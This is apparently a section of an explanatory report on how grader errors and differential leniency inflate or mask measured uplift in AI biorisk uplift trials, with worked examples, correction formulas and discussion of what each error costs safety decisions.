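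### From pass rates to measured uplift

Imagine a trial in which people write plans for making yoghurt and graders judge each plan workable or not. A plan can pass because it works and the grader recognises that, or because it has a fatal error and the grader misses it. The share of plans that pass in either arm is therefore

share passed = workable share × true pass rate + flawed share × false pass rate

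*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the "classical misclassification relationship", and it applies to any imperfect yes-or-no test.

Let *pA* and *pC* be the true shares of workable plans in the AI arm and the control arm. Let *s* be the true pass rate, which we assume is the same in both arms, and *fC* the control arm's false pass rate. *D* is the extra false pass rate in the AI arm, so graders pass a share *fC* + *D* of its flawed plans. If graders are harsher on the AI arm, *D* is negative. The shares passed are then

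AI arm: *pA* × *s* + (1 − *pA*)(*fC* + *D*)

control arm: *pC* × *s* + (1 − *pC*) × *fC*

Measured uplift is the first line minus the second. The terms with *s* leave *s*(*pA* − *pC*). The terms with *fC* leave −*fC*(*pA* − *pC*), because an arm with more workable plans has fewer flawed ones for graders to pass by mistake. Only the term with *D* remains, so

observed difference = (*s* − *fC*)(*pA* − *pC*) + (1 − *pA*)*D*

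The first term is the real uplift multiplied by *s* − *fC*, which measures how well graders tell workable plans from flawed ones. Perfect graders have an *s* of 1 and an *fC* of 0, so they report the real uplift in full. Graders who pass 90% of workable plans and 40% of flawed ones report half of it, and graders who pass both kinds at the same rate report none of it.

The second term is the extra leniency toward the AI arm, multiplied by the share of that arm's plans that are flawed. When almost every plan would fail, this share is close to 1, so nearly all the extra leniency appears as uplift. If 5% of the AI arm's plans work, ten percentage points of extra leniency add 9.5 points to measured uplift. Ten points of real uplift add only 8 points, even if graders are good and pass 90% of workable plans and 10% of flawed ones.

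*D* can differ from zero even if fluency has no effect on graders. A grader who finds each fatal error 38% of the time passes 15% of plans with four such errors and 38% of plans with two. If the control arm's flawed plans have four errors each and the AI arm's have two, *D* is 23 points, even though the grader reads every plan with the same care. The AI arm's flawed plans are closer to working, but they would all still fail.

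Graders might also pass workable plans more often in one arm. If the pass rate for workable plans were *E* higher in the AI arm, this would add *pA* × *E* to the observed difference, which is only one point if *E* is 10 points and a tenth of the AI-arm plans work.

### Three trials with misleading results

In each of these invented trials, graders pass 90% of the workable plans.

| | Workable plans, control / AI | False pass rate, control / AI | Plans passed, control / AI | Real uplift | Measured uplift |
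|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 5% / 10% | 10% / 30% | 14% / 36% | 5 points | 22 points |
| Masking by equal leniency | 5% / 30% | 40% / 40% | 42.5% / 55% | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| Masking by harsher reading of AI-style text | 5% / 30% | 30% / 10% | 33% / 34% | 25 points | 1 point |

In the inflation case, the model slightly increases the number of workable plans, but its fluent prose makes graders much more likely to pass flawed ones. In the control arm, 5 of 100 people write workable plans. Graders pass an average of 4.5 of these and 9.5 of the 95 flawed plans, for a pass rate of 14%. In the AI arm, they pass 9 of the 10 workable plans and 27 of the 90 flawed ones, for a pass rate of 36%. Of the 22 percentage points of measured uplift, 4 come from the real improvement and 18 from the graders' extra leniency toward flawed plans.

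When graders are equally lenient to both arms, *D* is zero and measured uplift is half the real figure. The control arm has 95 flawed plans and the AI arm has 70, so the same false pass rate gives the control arm 38 undeserved passes and the AI arm 28. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same effect in medical trials, where a treatment looks less effective than it is if the trial misjudges patients' improvement equally often in both arms.

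Equal leniency also makes uplift harder to detect. With 45 people in each arm, about the size of Amazon's groups, a trial with perfect graders would have roughly a 90% chance of finding the 25-point difference statistically significant. With these lenient graders, the chance falls to just over 20%, and raising it to 80% would take about 250 people per arm. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* made a similar calculation for a hospital trial with 2,512 patients. With perfect records, the trial could detect a difference as small as 5.4 points. That minimum rose as the records became less accurate, but stayed below 10 points even when they identified only 80% of cases and 80% of non-cases. A large enough trial can therefore detect a difference despite equal leniency, but it will underestimate that difference.

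Graders could be harsher in the third case if they recognise AI writing, as the programmers in Kabir's study usually did, and distrust it. The real uplift adds 15 points to the measured difference, and the harsher grading removes 14. A developer would see almost no difference between the arms, even though people with the model are six times as likely to write a plan that works.

Small differences in accuracy between groups can bias a result in either direction. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated studies that compared infection in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The vaccine looked less effective than it was when testing found 97.5% of infections among the vaccinated and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, and slightly more effective when those rates were swapped. Testing in these simulations had no false positives. A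 false positive rate of 1% distorted results much more in some cases, because infections were rare. Workable attack plans are also rare, so a few false passes can outnumber the true ones.

The same reasoning applies to trials that average scores rather than count passes. Suppose graders score the AI arm's plans half a point too high and the control arm's half a point too low. Their average error is zero, but measured uplift is a full point too high, which is the minimum Amazon's team required before a difference could count. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives this result for studies in which a language model stands in for human participants. If a study reports only its graders' average error, the graders could look accurate even when their errors produced the whole effect.

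### When graders count errors

Counting errors avoids some of these problems, because a plan with four fatal errors no longer gets the same verdict as a plan with one. But graders can count only the errors they find. Suppose plans average 8 fatal errors in the control arm and 6 in the AI arm. Graders find 80% of the errors in the control plans but only 50% in the AI plans, because the AI plans read more smoothly. They count an average of 6.4 errors in the control plans and 3.0 in the AI plans, so a real gap of 2 errors looks like a gap of 3.4.

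Of those 3.4 errors, 1.6 are the gap that graders would measure if they found 80% of the errors in both arms. The other 1.8 are errors in the AI arm's plans that graders missed but would have found at the control arm's detection rate. If the detection rates were reversed, graders would count 4.0 errors in the control arm and 4.8 in the AI arm, and the model would appear to make plans worse.

If graders find half the errors in both arms, they count 4 in the control arm and 3 in the AI arm. The gap shrinks to 1, but the ratio is still correct at three quarters. A trial that reports the ratio as well as the gap is therefore partly protected against misses that are equally common in both arms. The ratio of pass rates is not protected in this way. In the example of masking by equal leniency, people with the model are six times as likely to write a workable plan, but their plans pass only 1.3 times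 as often.

### Correcting the result with seeded plans

A study that has measured its graders' pass rates can work backwards from the share of plans they passed to the share that really work:

true share = (observed share − false pass rate) / (true pass rate − false pass rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and recommend it for AI graders. In the inflation case, it gives

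AI arm: (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10

control arm: (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

The difference is 5 points, which is the real uplift.

Kim and colleagues applied the correction in their study of peer review, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of criticisms made the same point. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 87% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3% of the others. They used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They note that this assumes the rates are the same across all of those pairs.

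The correction becomes unstable when graders can hardly tell workable plans from flawed ones. If they pass 90% of workable plans and 80% of flawed ones, the formula divides by 0.1, the difference between those rates, which multiplies any error in the observed share by ten. With 45 plans in an arm, changing one verdict shifts the estimated share of workable plans by 22 percentage points. If graders pass both kinds equally often, their verdicts contain no information about which plans work, and the formula divides by zero.

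Using too few seeded plans causes a similar problem. Suppose the organisers of the inflation trial test their graders on only ten flawed plans in the AI arm's style. Graders would pass three on average, but about 15% of the time they would pass one or none. An estimate based on one pass puts the share of workable plans at 33% instead of 10%. Graders would pass five or more about as often, and five passes give an impossible estimate of minus 35%.

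Even 200 test readings don't make the corrected uplift precise. Suppose graders read 50 flawed and 50 workable seeded plans in each arm's style, and the trial has 45 plans per arm. By Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula, the corrected uplift is then 5 points, plus or minus 34. The uncorrected uplift looks much more precise, at 22 points plus or minus 17, but its range barely includes the true uplift. Even unlimited seeded plans would only narrow the corrected range to plus or minus 27, because 45 plans per arm are too few.

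Where only a tenth of plans work, most of the uncertainty from testing comes from the false pass rate, so the organisers can use their test readings more efficiently by giving most of them to flawed plans. For the AI arm of the inflation trial, the same formula gives a split of about 14 readings of flawed plans to one of a workable plan.

### Why each arm needs its own correction

If fluency affects graders' verdicts, error rates measured on one set of seeded plans may not apply to both arms, though using one set would take less work. According to Lee and colleagues, error rates from one set of answers remain valid for another if a grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct.

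In the inflation case, a mixed set of seeded plans would give an average false pass rate of 20%. Applying that rate to both arms puts the share of workable plans at 23% in the AI arm and minus 9% in the control arm. The corrected uplift is then 31 points, further from the true 5 points than the uncorrected 22.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two AI judges marked answers to biology questions from two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than they were with Qwen 2.5's. Their raw marks put Gemma 3 behind by 11.5 and 12.7 points. Applying the same correction to both models increased those deficits to 21.8 and 33.0 points, with uncertainty ranges that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately avoided these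 confident mistakes, but the ranges were too wide to be useful.

Applying the same correction to both arms doesn't change the difference between their average scores. If graders overrate the AI arm by 1.5 points and the control arm by 0.5, subtracting the average error of 1 point from both arms still leaves the difference 1 point too high. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that checking more texts doesn't reduce this bias, but correcting each arm separately removes it. The paper also explains why grading errors are likely to differ between arms when a treatment changes how people write. For example, a course that teaches students to organise their essays may change how accurately a machine scores them.

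Fiedler got better estimates from a method that starts with true labels for a sample of each model's own answers. An uplift study could get such labels for yoghurt plans by carrying out some from each arm. It can't carry out attack plans, so it has to rely on seeded plans that resemble each arm's submissions. The seeded plans should match each arm's submissions in the number and kind of errors as well as in style, since graders are more likely to pass plans with fewer errors.

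### A field experiment that compared its grader's bias between groups

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, checked whether their grader treated two groups differently. Their experiment included 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot. In the morning, the control group used Copilot however they liked for a task in pairs, then had standard training before an individual task. In the afternoon, the treatment group had to follow a set procedure for using Copilot in pairs, then learned to treat it as a "thought partner". GPT-4o-mini scored the documents on two scales, one out of 22 points and the other out of 20.

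Eight trained people also graded a sample of the documents without knowing the group assignments or the AI's scores. On the 61 documents that two people had scored, the AI grader's marks averaged 4.9 points higher than theirs. This gap did not differ significantly between the groups on either the paired task (p = 0.18) or the individual task (p = 0.12). Farach and colleagues concluded that differences in grading error had not distorted the treatment effects.

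That conclusion is too strong. A p-value of 0.18 doesn't mean the biases are probably equal, because a small sample can easily produce that value when they differ. The paper also gives neither the size of the difference nor a range for it.

By a rough calculation, the check had less than a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the grader's bias really differed by 2 points. This assumes that the 61 documents were evenly divided, with about 15 per group for each task, and that the gap between AI and human scores had a standard deviation of 4 points across documents. The 4-point figure is a guess.

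A bias of that size matters more when the measured effect is small. On the paired task, the treatment group scored almost 5 points lower, and the check would probably have detected a bias large enough to explain the whole difference. On the individual task, the treatment group scored about 0.8 points higher, so an undetected bias could account for all of that or hide a larger difference.

The AI grader may also have favored the control group. It tended to give longer documents higher scores, and on the paired task the control group's documents averaged 740 words, compared with 454 for the treatment group. Adjusting for length cut the difference between the groups from 5.0 points to 3.3. But the longer documents may have been better, so the adjustment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to bias.

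An equivalence test would have been more informative. Researchers decide how large a difference in bias they can tolerate, then check whether the plausible range for the difference lies entirely within that limit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering such tests when researchers expect little or no effect. Showing that two biases agree to within one point would take about 275 documents per group for each task, again assuming a standard deviation of 4 points.

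Finding no significant difference in how well judges assess two models may not be enough to justify using the same correction for both. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no such difference between two models with almost identical accuracy. The shared correction still put one model 6 or 9 points behind the other, and the ranges excluded zero.

The Gap experiment also provides little evidence about how people with AI compare with those without it, because everyone had the same tool. The human graders agreed with each other only modestly, so their scores are an uncertain standard. If fluent writing misled the human graders and the AI grader equally, comparing their scores would not reveal it.

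### What each mistake costs a safety decision

If inflated uplift leads a developer to restrict a model unnecessarily, many of the people who lose access will be students, doctors and scientists with harmless questions. In a review of *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Anthropic's system to switch users to an older model. The complaint illustrates how an unnecessary restriction would affect users, though it isn't evidence that a grading error led to those restrictions. False alarms also take up safety staff's time.

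If grading masks real uplift, the developer may give a dangerous model weaker safeguards. In 2026, WDBO quoted Anthropic as saying that safeguards on its 2025 models had been "less stringent" because those models were well below the level at which they could help sophisticated users with dangerous research. That reasoning holds only if the tests would have detected such help. Withdrawing a model later may not undo the harm, because an attacker may already have a plan, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

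Decision-makers can allow for one error being more harmful than the other. Suppose missing a dangerous model is 20 times as harmful as restricting a safe one. Restricting a model then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A trial that finds no significant uplift but can't rule out a large effect may leave that chance well above 5%.

Developers have sometimes acted before they had firm evidence. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out dangerous uplift. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company calling this decision "precautionary and provisional". In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 posed a low risk of contributing to a catastrophe with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, though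 the risk was higher than for any earlier model and significantly uncertain. It gave only vetted users access to the model's biological abilities.

Developers also have options between full release and full restriction. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the main thresholds and adding warning levels between them, triggered by signs that a model removes particular obstacles. Some protections could then begin before anyone had shown that the model helps with a complete attack. A grading error near one threshold would also matter less than if a single result determined all the protections.

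### Whether lenient grading gives a safe upper bound

Lenient grading may seem like a prudent way to set an upper limit on the danger. If graders who give every plan the benefit of the doubt still find few that would work, stricter graders would presumably find even fewer.

This argument holds for the number of workable plans in one arm, as long as graders rarely reject a plan that works. If graders pass 90% of workable plans and 30% of unworkable ones, the share of plans that pass is higher than the share that work whenever fewer than 75% work. Lee and colleagues show this for an AI grader with the same error rates. In an uplift study, the share of workable plans will usually be far below 75%.

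In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, an average below 1.8 critical failures would have triggered a warning. Missed failures lower the count, so they make a warning more likely. Graders counted an average of 4.3, and any failures they missed would put the true average even higher. They could have overlooked a true average below 1.8 only by counting failures that weren't there.

But the argument fails for uplift, because uplift is a difference between arms, and leniency in the control arm reduces it. If graders are equally lenient in both arms, passing 40% of flawed plans turns 25 points of real uplift into 12.5 measured points, and passing 70% turns it into 5. A developer that chose lenient graders as a precaution, then acted only on large differences between arms, would be less likely to notice a dangerous model.

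Using the AI arm's pass rate alone would avoid this, but the result would be hard to interpret. With a false pass rate of 40%, graders would pass 40 of 100 plans even if none of them worked. The developer would also restrict models that added nothing to what people could already do with the internet.

Uplift studies may also underestimate a model for reasons unrelated to grading. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes evaluation scores as typically lower bounds on capability, because a motivated user with time and better tools can often get more from a model than testers do. Lenient grading might offset this underestimate in a single arm's score, but equal leniency in both arms makes measured uplift even smaller.

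A developer that wants a cautious estimate can instead calculate how large the real uplift could be under plausible error rates. Rearranging the equation for the observed difference gives

real uplift = (observed difference − (1 − *pA*)*D*) / (*s* − *fC*)

Suppose a trial measures 1 point of uplift, and graders pass 90% of sound plans and 30% of the control arm's flawed plans. If they treat both arms alike, the real uplift is about 2 points. If they grade the AI arm more harshly, passing 20 percentage points fewer of its flawed plans, the real uplift could be 25 points. The developer can't treat the 1-point result as reassuring unless evidence from seeded plans rules out such harshness.

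The same approach can test a high result. Suppose 5% of plans work in each arm. For grading alone to produce the 22-point uplift in the inflation case, the share of flawed plans that graders pass would have to be 23 percentage points higher in the AI arm than in the control arm. A study could use seeded plans to check for a gap that large.
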